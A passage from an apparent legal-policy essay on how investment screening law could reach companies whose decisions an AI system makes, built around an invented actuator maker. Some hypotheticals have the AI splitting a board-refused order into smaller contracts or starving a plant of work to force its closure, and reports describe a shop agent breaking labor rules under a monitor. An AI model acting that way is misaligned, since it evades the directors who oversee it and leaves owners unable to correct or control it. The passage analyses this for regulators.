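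| Newport Wafer Fab | Nexperia | Its stake rose from 14 to 100 percent | Deciding what the factory made | Its shareholding | Order to sell at least 86 percent |
| Nexperia | Zhang, and Wingtech through its votes | Complaints about Zhang's management | Moving technology abroad; dismissing managers | Accounts from directors and the ministry | Temporary veto; Zhang suspended; votes transferred |
| Xella | The Bermuda parent, according to Hungary | Purchase of a quarry | Control of a local gravel supply | Chain of shareholdings | Veto, which the EU's highest court found unjustified |
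| U.S. Steel | Nippon Steel | Purchase of all the shares | Closing plants; discouraging trade complaints | Terms of the purchase | Golden share; American directors |
| Pirelli | Sinochem | Planned change to a shareholder pact | Choosing directors and the chief executive | Its stake and the pact | Limits on whom it could nominate |
| Northern Minerals | Yuxiao and its alleged associates | Purchases that took their combined stake above 10 percent | Combined votes | Mostly unpublished; one company's transfer to its own director | Orders to sell; penalties; voting ban |

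Every controller in the table is a person or a company. In five of the seven cases, the review began because someone bought shares. The exceptions are Pirelli, where the shareholders planned to change their pact, and the Dutch measures at Nexperia, which were not based on a screening law. Officials usually relied on documents such as share registers and contracts to show who had power. The TikTok case is the only one in which they relied mainly on what a company could do with a piece of software.

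A company could hand its decisions to an AI system without producing any such documents. An invented example shows how the rules would apply.

### An invented parts maker

Suppose an American company called Calder makes actuators, the devices that move the flaps and rudders of military aircraft. Two American citizens own it, one with 60 percent of the shares and the other with 40 percent. The majority owner chooses three of the five directors, and the minority owner chooses the other two but has no special vetoes.

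Calder started using an AI system to plan production three years ago, and the system now prepares every proposal that goes to the board. Last year the board approved 412 of its 415 proposals, or 99.3 percent. The system also signs contracts worth less than $250,000 without anyone's approval. Last year it signed 1,600 of these, worth $30,000 on average, which made up $48 million of the $80 million that Calder spent on supplies and services.

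On six of the ten important matters that define control in American law, the system only makes proposals. On the other four, it makes at least some of the decisions itself:

| Important matter | What the system does at Calder |
|---|---|
| Selling or leasing principal assets | Proposes |
| Merging, reorganizing or dissolving the company | Proposes |
| Closing, moving or altering facilities | Proposes closures, but decides how much work each plant gets |
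| Budget, major spending, debt and dividends | Proposes |
| New lines of business | Proposes |
| Significant contracts | Decides those under $250,000 and proposes the rest |
| Policies on confidential information | Proposes the policies, but decides who gets access to each file |
| Appointing and dismissing senior managers | Proposes |
| Appointing and dismissing staff with access to sensitive technology | Decides, below the level of manager |
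| Amending the founding documents | Proposes |

The system clearly decides one of the ten matters, since it hires and dismisses technicians who work with sensitive designs. That may be enough to establish control. In one of the regulation's examples, a foreign fund with 7 percent of the votes controlled a company because it could end significant contracts.

The contracts are harder to classify. A single $30,000 contract is not significant to a company of Calder's size, but together these contracts make up 60 percent of its purchases. The system could drop Calder's main supplier of bearings without signing or canceling anything above its limit. The regulation also covers "similarly important" matters, and an official could argue that choosing most of a company's suppliers is one.

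The system's power to assign work raises a similar difficulty. Only the board can close a plant, but the system could send a plant fewer orders each month until it was losing money, then propose closing it. The directors would still vote, but by then they might have little reason to refuse.

The system may still have control over matters on which it only makes proposals, because control, according to the eCFR, includes the power to "determine, direct, take, reach, or cause decisions". The board takes the decisions, but a system that writes every proposal and gets nearly all of them approved arguably causes them. Calder's lawyers could answer that the directors cause their own decisions by voting, and that any persuasive consultant would otherwise control its clients. This is a good objection for most companies, but it is weaker at Calder because the directors never see a proposal from anyone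 else.

### What 412 approvals prove

The American definition covers control "whether or not exercised", so the board would have control even if it had approved all 415 proposals. The majority owner also has control, because she can replace three of the five directors at any time. An official who considered only this would conclude that Calder is an ordinary American company under American control.

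But several parties can control a company at once, so the board's control doesn't rule out control by the system. The official would still need to know whether the directors' veto limits what the system does in practice. The approval rate can't settle this, because directors who read nothing would approve nearly everything, and so would careful directors whose system had learned what they would accept and proposed nothing else. The careful directors would have a lot of influence even though they rarely refused anything, as the American government might at U.S. Steel.

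The time the board spends in meetings would also be useful evidence. Suppose it meets once a month for four hours. It then has 48 hours a year for 415 proposals, or just under seven minutes each, even if it discusses nothing else. That may be enough time to review a routine steel order, but not a proposal for a new factory.

The official could also ask independent engineers to judge all 415 proposals without telling them how the board voted, because the board's 99.3 percent approval rate doesn't show what share of the bad proposals it caught. If the engineers would have rejected 23, including the three that the board refused, the board caught only 13 percent of the bad proposals. If they would have rejected those three and just one other, it caught 75 percent.

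It also matters whether the three refusals changed what Calder did. Suppose the directors refused a $900,000 order of machine tools, and the system then bought the same tools under four contracts of $225,000 each. The veto would have changed nothing. If Calder instead went without the tools, the veto still works, at least for that kind of decision.

Directors may also have a power they cannot afford to use. Suppose Calder would need six weeks to resume production without the system and has enough cash for four. The directors could switch the system off, but doing so would probably bankrupt the company. Under the American definition, the cost of using a power does not matter, so the directors' position is the same as if they could replace the system in an afternoon. The Nexperia case showed that having legal power over a company can be very different from being obeyed. An official would learn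 more from records of what happened the last time the system failed than from the company's bylaws.

Calder's lawyers can also argue more simply that the system is like a chief executive. Many chief executives get almost everything they propose approved, but people don't usually say that they control the company in place of its owners. The regulation treats the power to dismiss senior managers as an important matter, which suggests that control belongs to whoever has that power. If so, a system that the board can switch off is more like an employee than an owner. The argument is strong if the board could find a replacement and judge whether it was doing a better job, as it usually can with a chief executive. If Calder's directors can do neither, the argument is much weaker.

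Whether screening law could reach Calder depends on who, if anyone, directs the system.

### If the system follows its owners' instructions

Suppose the owners tell the system what they want, such as steady profits and no layoffs in Ohio, and it does as they ask, changing its proposals when they change their minds. The owners then control Calder through it, much as they would through a loyal manager, even if the system makes thousands of decisions they never hear about.

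CFIUS has no jurisdiction here. Both owners are Americans, so there is no foreign person, and the only thing anyone has acquired is software. British law can also cover domestic buyers, but it would apply only if someone gained control of Calder.

This result seems right for a law about foreign investment. The owners might use the system badly, or the minority owner might object that it serves only the majority, but other laws deal with those problems. Not covering this case would be a serious gap only if officials could not distinguish it from one where the system had stopped following the owners' instructions, and the two might look alike from outside for years.

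### If a foreign supplier can change the system

Suppose that Calder rents the system for $3 million a year from a software company formed and based in Singapore. The software company owns no shares in Calder, but its engineers can retrain the system remotely and change the instructions it follows. They could make it favor certain suppliers, or run down the plant that makes parts for one type of aircraft, and Calder's directors might never notice.

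The supplier is a foreign person, and it probably has control as the American regulation defines it. The definition includes indirect power and power held through "contractual arrangements" or "other means". Unexercised power also counts, as it does for a board, so the supplier need not have ever used its access.

There must also be a transaction, and it is hard to identify one here. Under the American rules, buying proprietary software does not count as acquiring a business. The rules do cover a long-term lease under which an outsider makes "substantially all business decisions", but Calder hasn't leased its business to anyone. Its directors also supervise the system and can end the contract, like the owner of the toll road in the Treasury Department's example. An official could argue that their supervision is nominal, but that would stretch a narrow provision.

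The result would change if the supplier bought a small stake in Calder, say 3 percent, as part of the same deal. The supplier would then have acquired an ownership interest, and CFIUS could consider the shares and the software contract together. The purchase could be a covered investment even without control, because Calder probably deals in critical technology and the deal would give the supplier access to non-public technical information.

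The order of events could matter, however. If the supplier rented out the system in one year and bought its 3 percent two years later, its lawyers could argue that the purchase gave it nothing new. CFIUS might answer that the parties had planned both steps from the start to evade review, but it would need evidence.

American law might reach the supplier in two other ways. A company that a foreign person controls is itself a foreign person, and that definition does not require a transaction. If the supplier controls Calder through the software, CFIUS could review Calder's next purchase of an American company, even though it could not review the software contract. If Calder does classified work, the officials who grant its security clearance could object to foreign influence even if nobody buys shares. They could threaten to withdraw the clearance, which would probably persuade Calder's owners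 to change suppliers.

Britain's law fits a firm directed by an AI system better, because a person can gain control of a company by acquiring a right "in relation to" it that lets them materially influence its policy. A contract that lets a supplier reprogram the AI system that produces every board proposal might well qualify, even if the supplier acquires no shares. But the parties would not have to notify the government in advance, so officials would have to find out about the contract for themselves.

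The EU's new screening regulation counts a supplier's leverage over a company only if the supplier also invests in that company. A supplier that only receives $3 million a year from Calder has not invested in it, so the regulation would not count that supplier's leverage.

Existing law can therefore apply to a foreign supplier in some cases, mostly when the supplier also buys shares. In each case, officials would treat the supplier as the controller and the AI system as its instrument, as Congress did with ByteDance and TikTok's algorithm.

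### If nobody directs the system

Suppose instead that the supplier was an American company that has since closed. Calder runs the system on its own computers. Nobody has given it new instructions for years, and the engineers who understood it have left. It still writes the proposals and signs the contracts, according to goals that no one, including the owners, chose in detail.

Officials would have no foreign person to investigate. American law doesn't recognize an AI system as a legal person. Only an individual can be a foreign national, so a system isn't one just because it lacks American nationality. It isn't a foreign entity either, because a computer program isn't formed under any country's law, even if it was written abroad. The regulations treat some sets of assets as entities, but only if an organization operates them as a business. Here that organization would be Calder, which is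 American.

There would be no transaction either. Calder's directors approved one proposal after another and gradually stopped asking for alternatives, but they never signed away their powers. A formal resolution letting the system sign contracts would leave a record, but it still wouldn't transfer an interest in the company to anyone. Similarly, the British law wouldn't apply, because no person would have acquired a right.

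Under American law, the majority owner would still count as the controller, because she has the power to vote her shares and replace the directors, whether or not she uses it. This may be the larger problem. An official who applied the regulation correctly would record her name and close the file, having learned little about who or what would decide Calder's next plant closure.

The result could change if the system acted through a foreign company. If somebody set up a company in Singapore, let the system make its decisions, and used the company to buy Calder, CFIUS would have a foreign entity and a transaction to review. It could block the purchase without deciding whether the system was a person. But it would have jurisdiction only because the company was formed abroad. A Delaware company with American owners and the same system making its decisions could buy Calder without a review.

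The Dutch court's measures at Nexperia would suit this version of Calder better than the other remedies in the table. The court needed only good reason to doubt that the company was pursuing sound policies, so it could act without a purchase or a foreign buyer. A temporary director like the one it appointed could order Calder's staff to switch off the AI system, provided the staff knew how to run the company without it.

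### The European fallback when officials find no human owner

Article 2(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lets officials who identify no human beneficial owner name a "legal person, entity or trust" instead. A lawyer could try to argue that an AI system is an entity under this fallback.

If Calder were a German company with the same two owners, the argument would fail, because the fallback applies only when officials identify no human being who owns *or* controls the company. The two owners would count even if they had lost all practical control.

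The fallback would matter if Calder's shares were spread among thousands of investors and no individual had a large stake. An official might then argue that the system is an entity that controls the company. The regulation's non-binding recitals give this argument some support, because they describe beneficial owners as the "true holders of influence" and refer to a "chain of control" as well as a chain of ownership.

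But a court would probably conclude from the rest of the text that an "entity" has to be some kind of organization. The word appears between "legal person" and "trust", two legal arrangements that can hold property. The definition of a foreign investor refers to an entity "established or otherwise organised" under a country's laws. The regulation also gives the parties to a decision a right to state their views and to go to court, and an AI system has no legal standing to do either.

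Even if this argument succeeded, it would achieve little. Identifying a beneficial owner helps officials judge the danger of an investment, but they still need a foreign investment to review. There would be none if a widely held German company had gradually come under the direction of its own software.

The provision on opaque ownership might be more useful. Suppose an investment fund in Singapore buys 12 percent of the German Calder. An AI system makes all the fund's decisions, and its managers can't explain how. The European Union's list of things that can make ownership opaque ends with "other mechanisms that obscure the identity of the beneficial owner". German officials could argue that the AI system is such a mechanism and count it against the fund. They would only have to find that they could not tell who was in charge, without deciding what kind of thing the system is.

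### How far AI systems run real businesses

No public example closely resembles Calder. The best evidence comes from small experimental shops that AI companies have set up using AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision.

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic, working with the AI safety testing firm Andon Labs, let its model Claude run a small automated store in its San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The store lost money. According to Anthropic, Claude claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer, and employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

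The second phase went better. Anthropic upgraded the model and gave it an AI superior, called Seymour Cash, to set goals and approve strategies. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, but it calls the results mixed and says the experiment exposed deep flaws in the agents' autonomy. The arrangement is a warning about Calder, because a company could add a second AI system to approve the first one's proposals, and its records would then show two stages of review with no human in either.

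Andon Labs went further in April 2026 by opening Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) says the lab gave Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and instructions to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the merchandise, advertised jobs and held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off. According to the German trade press report *KI-Agentin Luna* (etailment, 2026), it also handles the shop's banking, bookkeeping, prices and work schedules.

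After about five months, a little over $60,000 of the budget was left. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and the AI model alone had cost about as much. Luna was charging $48 for a history book that normally sells for $25. Andon Labs pays $7,500 a month in rent, so five months of rent and the AI bill come to $57,500, which leaves almost nothing for wages and stock. The budget therefore probably doesn't include all of the shop's costs, and the true loss may be larger.

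In August the lab announced that Luna had dismissed an employee. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. The headline attributes the decision to the AI system, but the fuller account in News Anyway is less clear-cut. The lab prompted Luna to search its memory for existing policies and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended "parting ways", and the lab's staff reviewed and carried out the recommendation.

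An official trying to establish who dismissed the worker would have to choose between Luna, which made the recommendation, and the humans who asked for it, reviewed it and acted on it. The humans seem to have made most of the decision in this case, although appointing and dismissing staff looks like Luna's job. The lab's co-founder Axel Backlund says that people always oversee high-stakes decisions, according to World Journal's Chinese-language report *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元*.

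Andon Labs also owns the shop through a subsidiary, signed the three-year lease and formally employs the workers. A separate program checks Luna's behavior against its instructions and alerts the lab if Luna breaks a rule. According to etailment, the lab has stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labor law. Under the American definition, Andon Labs clearly controls the shop. Luna runs much of the daily business under this close supervision, so the shop resembles the version of Calder in which the system follows its owners' instructions.

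A boutique is also a poor guide to a factory, because its mistakes do little harm and it has few suppliers and hardly any secrets. Most of what outsiders know about the shop comes from Andon Labs, which has an interest in attracting attention, though its willingness to publish embarrassing details makes its account more believable. Still, the agents have taken on much more in a year. The office store was a month-long trial, while Luna has had a street address, a payroll to manage and a bank account since the spring.

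Owners under pressure to earn a profit might not keep such a close watch, since the people who review a model's decisions cost money. They might also prefer more ruthless models. Lukas Petersson, the lab's other co-founder, approves of Luna's kindness to its staff but says that such models made more money in tests.

### AI as something to protect from foreign buyers

Screening officials already pay a lot of attention to AI, but mostly as a technology that a foreign investor might acquire or misuse. MLex (2026) reported in June that agentic AI and data centers were a top concern at CFIUS. Mark Skerry, a private lawyer who advises clients on CFIUS matters, made the strongest claim, that the committee was giving its greatest scrutiny to autonomous agents, particularly in aerospace and defense. Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads CFIUS, spoke more generally, calling AI "top of mind"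 and saying that his staff ask how someone could weaponize it and whether companies are training models on personal data.

Some of these concerns resemble the one about the foreign supplier in the Calder example. MLex expects investigators to be skeptical of software that connects a company's sensitive internal systems to outside parties, whether or not the software uses AI. The same article notes that someone could tamper with algorithms in the supply chains for new weapons. In both cases, the danger is that a foreign party could get access to the software. CFIUS would have no similar reason to examine an American agent running an American company without foreign involvement.

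The EU's regulation takes the same approach. Its recitals list algorithms, along with trade secrets and databases, as assets that officials should protect because security could suffer if they leaked or became unavailable. A foreign investor will need permission to buy into a company that develops certain kinds of AI, but won't need it merely because an AI system makes the company's decisions.

China provided the clearest example in April 2026, when it ordered the American company Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. Manus provides an AI agent that can write software, research markets and prepare budgets. Butterfly Effect, a company founded in Beijing, launched the agent in March 2025 and moved the business to Singapore that summer. Meta announced the purchase in December, reportedly for more than $2 billion, and said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership".

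On April 27, the office that runs China's foreign investment reviews issued an order against Meta's acquisition of the AI startup Manus. The one-sentence order required the parties to withdraw the deal, according to Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026). Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) gives no reasons beyond "laws and regulations". Meta replied that it had complied fully with the law. *The Manus Decision* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the order as the first publicly confirmed use of the Chinese review system to unwind a cross-border AI deal.

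China's definition of control would easily have covered the purchase. According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), control includes owning more than half of a company, having enough votes to materially influence its decisions, or being able to materially influence its business decisions, personnel, finance or technology in some other way. The explicit mention of technology is unusual, and it would help an official argue that a foreign software supplier controlled a company like Calder, although the Chinese rules also require a foreign investment.

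It was harder to explain why Chinese law applied at all. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots* points out that the deal appeared to take place outside China, between a Delaware company and a Singaporean one. Trivium China's *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* suggests two possible grounds. The original parent company might still have had a presence in China, or officials might have decided that the technology should never have left. Zhou thinks officials disregarded the move to Singapore because the technology, the founders and much of the data came from China. This is plausible, but the government has not confirmed it.

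In the Xella case, the EU's highest court looked only at where the buyer was formed. If Zhou is right, Chinese officials did the opposite, apparently treating the seller's place of registration as a formality. A government that wants jurisdiction badly enough can evidently find a connection, though China could still point to a purchase by a foreign buyer.

Meta had already combined some of Manus's technology with its own systems, and Manus's investors had already received their money. The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*, citing The Wall Street Journal, says China gave the parties several weeks to restore the Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from Meta's systems. In June Meta cut off Manus's staff from its internal data. Chinese officials would probably struggle to check from outside that Meta had removed everything, and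 its engineers would presumably remember what they had learned.

The separation took about four months. In August, Manus warned some users to back up their data, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. On September 1 it announced that it was independent again. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus annonce reprendre ses activités de manière indépendante* reports that the founders still run the company. The founders and other investors bought it back, and its parent raised more than $500 million in October, according to Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026).

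Manus runs its agent on large language models from Western companies instead of building its own. An official looking for a supplier who could change the agent's behavior would therefore have to examine those models' developers as well as Manus.

The agent can also do some of what Calder's system does, such as preparing a budget. The Chinese order determined who could own Manus, so it would not have applied to a Chinese manufacturer that was only a customer, even if the manufacturer let the agent prepare every budget and eventually stopped questioning the results.

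## Proposals for bringing AI-directed firms within reach of screening

If nobody directed the AI system at Calder, the fictional parts maker, there would be no foreign person and no transaction to review under American screening law. Several writers and legislators have proposed rules that might fill one of these gaps, though mostly to address crime, hidden wealth or liability for accidents.

Calder at least had two owners and a board. Some American lawyers think a company could operate without either.

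### A company without owners

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that existing statutes let anyone put software in charge of a limited liability company (LLC) and then leave. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member, which is roughly what a shareholder is in a corporation.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement, the contract that governs it. The agreement commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
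3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that the software needs.
4. The founder withdraws, and the LLC has no members.

The company could still own property, sign contracts and sue, so the software would have most of the practical powers of a legal person, even though no legislature had granted it any. The software would not have to be very intelligent. Bayern suggests that a program that buys and sells cloud computing would be enough, as long as the company had a lawyer on retainer, because a company that never answers a lawsuit can lose by default.

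Most of the criticism concerns the fourth step. Matthew Scherer, another legal scholar, objects that courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left. In Bayern's summary, such a company might fit the literal words of the statutes but would violate their intent and structure. Bayern draws a separate objection from Lauren Scholz's work, that an agreement to do whatever software decides may be too indefinite to enforce.

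Bayern replies that courts already enforce much vaguer agreements, and that lawyers once regarded the one-person company as a loophole too. He also offers two ways around the fourth step. The founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then withdraw from both. Each company's only member would then be the other company. Alternatively, some people could remain as members under an agreement that made it practically impossible for them to overrule the software. He adds that one willing state would be enough, because other states generally accept the rules of the state where a company was formed.

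These workarounds are more convincing than the comparison with one-person companies. A judge who disliked a memberless company could perhaps find a reason to dissolve it, but two companies that own each other look fairly ordinary. Still, Bayern is arguing about how courts should read the statutes, and he describes what would follow if they agreed.

A company of this kind could probably buy Calder without a CFIUS review, because it would be American and no foreigner would control it. This might be true even if the founder were foreign. The LLC would be a foreign person while he was its member, but after he left he could no longer direct it, although the software would keep pursuing the goals he had chosen. CFIUS could argue that he had designed the arrangement to evade review, but it would need evidence of his purpose.

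*Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) accepts Bayern's reading of the law and finds the result alarming. According to LoPucki, algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of most types of company in most countries, not only American LLCs. States compete for incorporation fees, and a company that dislikes one state's rules can easily move to another. LoPucki expects companies controlled by algorithms to be most successful in crime, since nobody can imprison an algorithm.

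The prediction about crime is speculative. LoPucki also reported that most commentators thought algorithms as sophisticated as those that had beaten the best Go players could run profitable businesses, but eight years later the AI-run shop in San Francisco was still losing money. His warning about detection has held up better. He wrote that American governments cannot tell who controls the companies they charter, and the federal government has since exempted domestic companies from its ownership register.

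### Counting anyone who benefits

An ordinary search for a company's beneficial owner would fail if the company had no members. The Tax Justice Network, an advocacy group that works on tax and financial secrecy, proposed a solution in 2025.

The group considers four ways AI systems might be involved in setting up or running companies. In two, a person remains in control and uses AI to invent a false identity or to register companies automatically. The group regards these as new versions of old problems. In the third, a person sets up a company and leaves an AI system in control of it. In the fourth, a person asks an AI system to make money, and the system itself decides to set up companies, which the person may not own any part of.

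The group does not count every automated company as AI-controlled. If someone writes a program that buys gold below one price and sells it above another, that person still controls the company, much as someone who sets up a trust can control it through instructions to the trustees. A founder who only pays for an AI service may have no such influence, because even the system's developers cannot always predict or explain what it does.

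The Tax Justice Network proposes treating anyone who benefits from a company, especially financially, as a beneficial owner. Colombia already counts the right to receive dividends when identifying beneficial owners. Officials would have to collect information about a company's bank accounts, assets and payments as well as its owners' passports. The group also suggests that the beneficial owners identified this way could be liable for harm the company caused.

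This proposal would identify a person when the chain of owners ends without one. At Calder, though, it would mostly give officials names they already had, since the two American owners receive the profits. If a Singapore software company could change the system, the $3 million Calder pays it each year might lead officials to that company. But they would also find every other business that Calder pays, and payment records do not show which of them can reprogram the system.

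The group assumes that people who use AI systems to run companies will want money from them. That is reasonable for tax evasion but less so for national security, because a foreign government that wanted to disrupt the supply of aircraft parts would not need to receive any money from the company.

### The A-corp

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that finding a responsible human is necessary but not enough. They call this "thin identity", which means connecting each of an AI system's actions to a person who may have to answer for it. "Thick identity" means sorting AI systems into separate agents with stable, coherent goals, so that the law can reward or punish the right one.

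Thick identity is difficult to establish because AI systems don't have bodies. One system can run as dozens of copies, and models from several companies can cooperate on a task. Developers can replace a system's parts until little of the original remains. If one copy of a system commits fraud, it isn't obvious whether to penalize that copy, all the copies, or everything that worked with them.

The article's answer is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. The founders would have to disclose who owned it, and a change of owner would take effect only after they recorded it publicly. The company would act through digital keys, which are secret codes that produce signatures other people can check but not forge:

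1. The owner gives a master key to an AI system that acts as manager.
2. The manager issues limited permissions to other AI systems, such as permission to make purchases of up to $100.
3. A bank or supplier checks the signature and the limit against a public registry before it accepts an instruction.
4. Investigators can later trace any signed act through the permissions to the master key, and from there to the company and its owners.

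Only an act with a valid signature would count as the company's act. Such an act would bind the company, which could not claim that a subordinate system had exceeded its authority.

The keys would provide thin identity, and Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives to provide thick identity. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so the system in charge of an A-corp would have good reason to share its permissions only with systems that had the same goals. An A-corp full of conflicting systems would waste its assets and fail. The A-corps that survived would behave like single agents and would try to avoid fines, which would reduce their resources.

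This second argument is a prediction about a kind of company that does not exist yet. Ordinary firms can survive for years while their managers work against one another, particularly if the firms face little competition. An A-corp could also coherently pursue goals that its owners never chose. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the owners might then withdraw the assets and close the company, but they would first have to notice what the company was doing.

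Screening officials could use the keys even if the prediction about incentives were wrong. Suppose Calder became an A-corp. The registry could show that its system is authorized to sign contracts under $250,000, and the signed records would include all 1,600 of last year's small contracts. If the system had split a refused $900,000 order into four smaller ones, an investigator could find the four orders without relying on anyone's memory.

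The records would be less helpful with Calder's larger decisions, because on most important matters the system only makes proposals and the directors approve them. The registry would record the approvals as human acts, with no sign that the directors had never seen an alternative. It would also store the company's owners, keys and permissions, but a supplier can retrain a system without holding any of its customer's keys. An official who followed the signatures would find Calder's two American owners and could miss the engineers in Singapore. A legislature could fix this by requiring A-corps to register everyone who can retrain or instruct the managing system.

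Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough companies to volunteer. A pedestrian cannot check an automated vehicle's credentials before being hit by it, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. They therefore recommend that the law eventually require AI systems to use registered A-corps for significant dealings with the public, and require businesses to check the AI systems' credentials. A narrower version would apply only to areas such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

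Argentina's government has proposed something similar but simpler. On May 29, 2026, it sent its Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. According to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a summary of the A-corp proposal by the same three scholars on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, these companies would have to state in their charters that they are automated, include "Automatizada" in their names, and pay for harm their AI agents caused. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personhood would open financial, economic and political systems to AI. The scholars reply that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration would at least make them legally visible. But they criticize the bill for omitting keys, a registry and disclosure of owners.

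A screening official could still use the Argentine label to search for automated companies by name. The label would not help with a company like Calder, which has a human board and would have no reason to register as automated.

### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have taken the opposite approach and denied AI systems legal status. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to do so since 2022. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs.

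Tennessee's law is the most recent. Its sponsors were worried partly about companies that had appointed robots as chief executives, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). The state Senate passed the bill 26 to 6 on April 6, 2026, and the House followed two days later, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. It became Public Chapter 781 that month. According to FastDemocracy's summary, the law excludes AI systems, algorithms, software, hardware and machines of every kind from the Tennessee Code's definition of a "person".

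This is only a definition and does not mention who may run a company. AI Frontiers points out that none of the four enacted laws settles whether a nonperson can run a corporation, which is a legal person. The Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 849*, as introduced, still included corporations, firms, companies and associations in its definition of "person". Bayern's memberless LLC would fit that wording, since the company would be the legal person and the software would only decide what it did. Arbel and colleagues note that a separate Tennessee statute recognizes decentralized autonomous organizations, which can use an algorithm to govern themselves.

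An Ohio bill would go further. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, contains these rules:

- An AI system may not be an officer, director or manager of a company, or serve in a similar role. Any such appointment is void.
- An AI system may not own property.
- The owner or user who directed or employed an AI system is responsible for harm it causes.
- Owners must maintain proper oversight of any system that could reasonably be expected to affect people's welfare, property or public safety.

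The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* listed the Ohio bill as pending in June 2026. Ohio was not among the four states that had enacted such laws as of September.

The ban on AI systems holding company office would ensure a human decision-maker, at least on paper. Calder's board would already comply because its directors are human. An official could argue that a system that hires and dismisses technicians is acting as a manager, even without the title. Calder would probably respond by having a human manager sign the letters. The official would then have the name of the person who signed, but the system could still choose whom to dismiss.

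The bill's definition of an AI system's owner is more promising. It covers anyone who "creates, controls, deploys, operates, or otherwise exercises authority over" the system, which would include the Singapore supplier as well as Calder. Someone investigating an accident could use this definition to hold the supplier to the duty of oversight. But the bill requires a report only after an incident involving death, significant injury or major property damage, so neither company would have to tell the government about the arrangement beforehand.

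### A possible filing duty

None of these measures would change a screening law. A legislature that wanted to do so could build on the existing American definition of control, which already lists ten important matters. A hypothetical filing duty might work like this:

- **Who files:** companies that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.
- **When:** within 30 days after an AI system starts to decide any of the ten matters without a person's approval, and once a year after that.
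- **What they report:** everyone who can retrain, instruct or switch off the system, how many of its proposals the directors refused, and how long the company could operate without it.
- **What officials can do:** cut off a supplier's remote access, require a yearly trial without the system, or appoint independent human directors like the proxy holders at foreign-owned defense contractors.

The annual report would matter because companies often delegate gradually. Calder's directors could count last year's refusals even though they could not easily name the day they stopped considering alternatives.

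Congress would have to change two parts of the present law. It would have to treat the delegation of important decisions as a transaction, even if nobody acquired an interest in the company. To reach a Calder with no foreign supplier, it would also have to drop the requirement of a foreign person. Britain's screening law has no such requirement. But without it, the American law would no longer be about foreign investment, and Congress might prefer to give the job to a different agency.

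The table shows what each measure would reveal in the two versions of Calder that present the most difficulty.

| Measure | If a Singapore supplier can change the system | If nobody directs the system |
|---|---|---|
| Counting anyone who benefits | The two owners, and the supplier among many other payees | The two owners |
| A-corp | The two owners and a record of what the system signed | The same |
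| Tennessee's definition | Nothing new | Nothing new |
| Ohio's ban on company office | A human manager who signs | A human manager who signs |
| Filing duty | The supplier, if Calder reports truthfully | That nobody can instruct the system, if Calder reports truthfully |

Only the filing duty directly requires a company to say who can change the system, but it depends on the company's honesty. Calder could claim that a manager approves every dismissal, and that the system therefore decides nothing. Officials could check that claim more easily if the law also required digital signatures like those A-corps would use, because the records would show if a manager had approved 60 dismissals in one minute.

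### Objections to these measures

One objection is that the law already makes people responsible. Arbel and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin's view that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among people when AI systems cause injuries. If Calder sells a defective actuator, the victims can sue Calder, and its owners may lose their investment. The owners therefore have a reason to supervise the system even without a new law.

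Arbel and colleagues answer with a comparison to Walmart. If a Walmart employee commits a murder, the law may punish the company, but it would be strange if the employee could not be punished too, since the employee can decide not to kill and Walmart cannot watch everyone all the time. An AI system's owners may likewise be unable to watch it constantly. The reply works only if punishment would influence the system, and nobody has tested that part of the A-corp theory.

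Screening officials can answer more simply that compensation may come too late. If a supplier secretly runs down the only plant that makes a part for a military aircraft, a court can award money but cannot quickly produce the part. Liability also doesn't help officials find out that the supplier has access. The objection does show that a company with attentive owners is less worrying than one without them, so officials could reasonably require less of it.

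Another objection is that a ban on AI directors would only create a market for nominees, people who lend their names and do as the software recommends. Ohio's bill partly addresses this by allowing failure to supervise a system to count as negligence. A director who might have to pay damages has a reason to read the software's recommendations. But the risk of damages is little deterrent to someone with no assets, and a company looking for a compliant director could choose such a person.

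Officials could make nominees less useful by testing whether the named directors can do the job. They might pick ten of last year's decisions and ask the directors to explain them without help from the AI system. They could also require the company to operate for a week with the system switched off. Nominees would struggle with both tests, but so would some honest directors of complicated companies, which is a reason to use the tests only in sensitive businesses.

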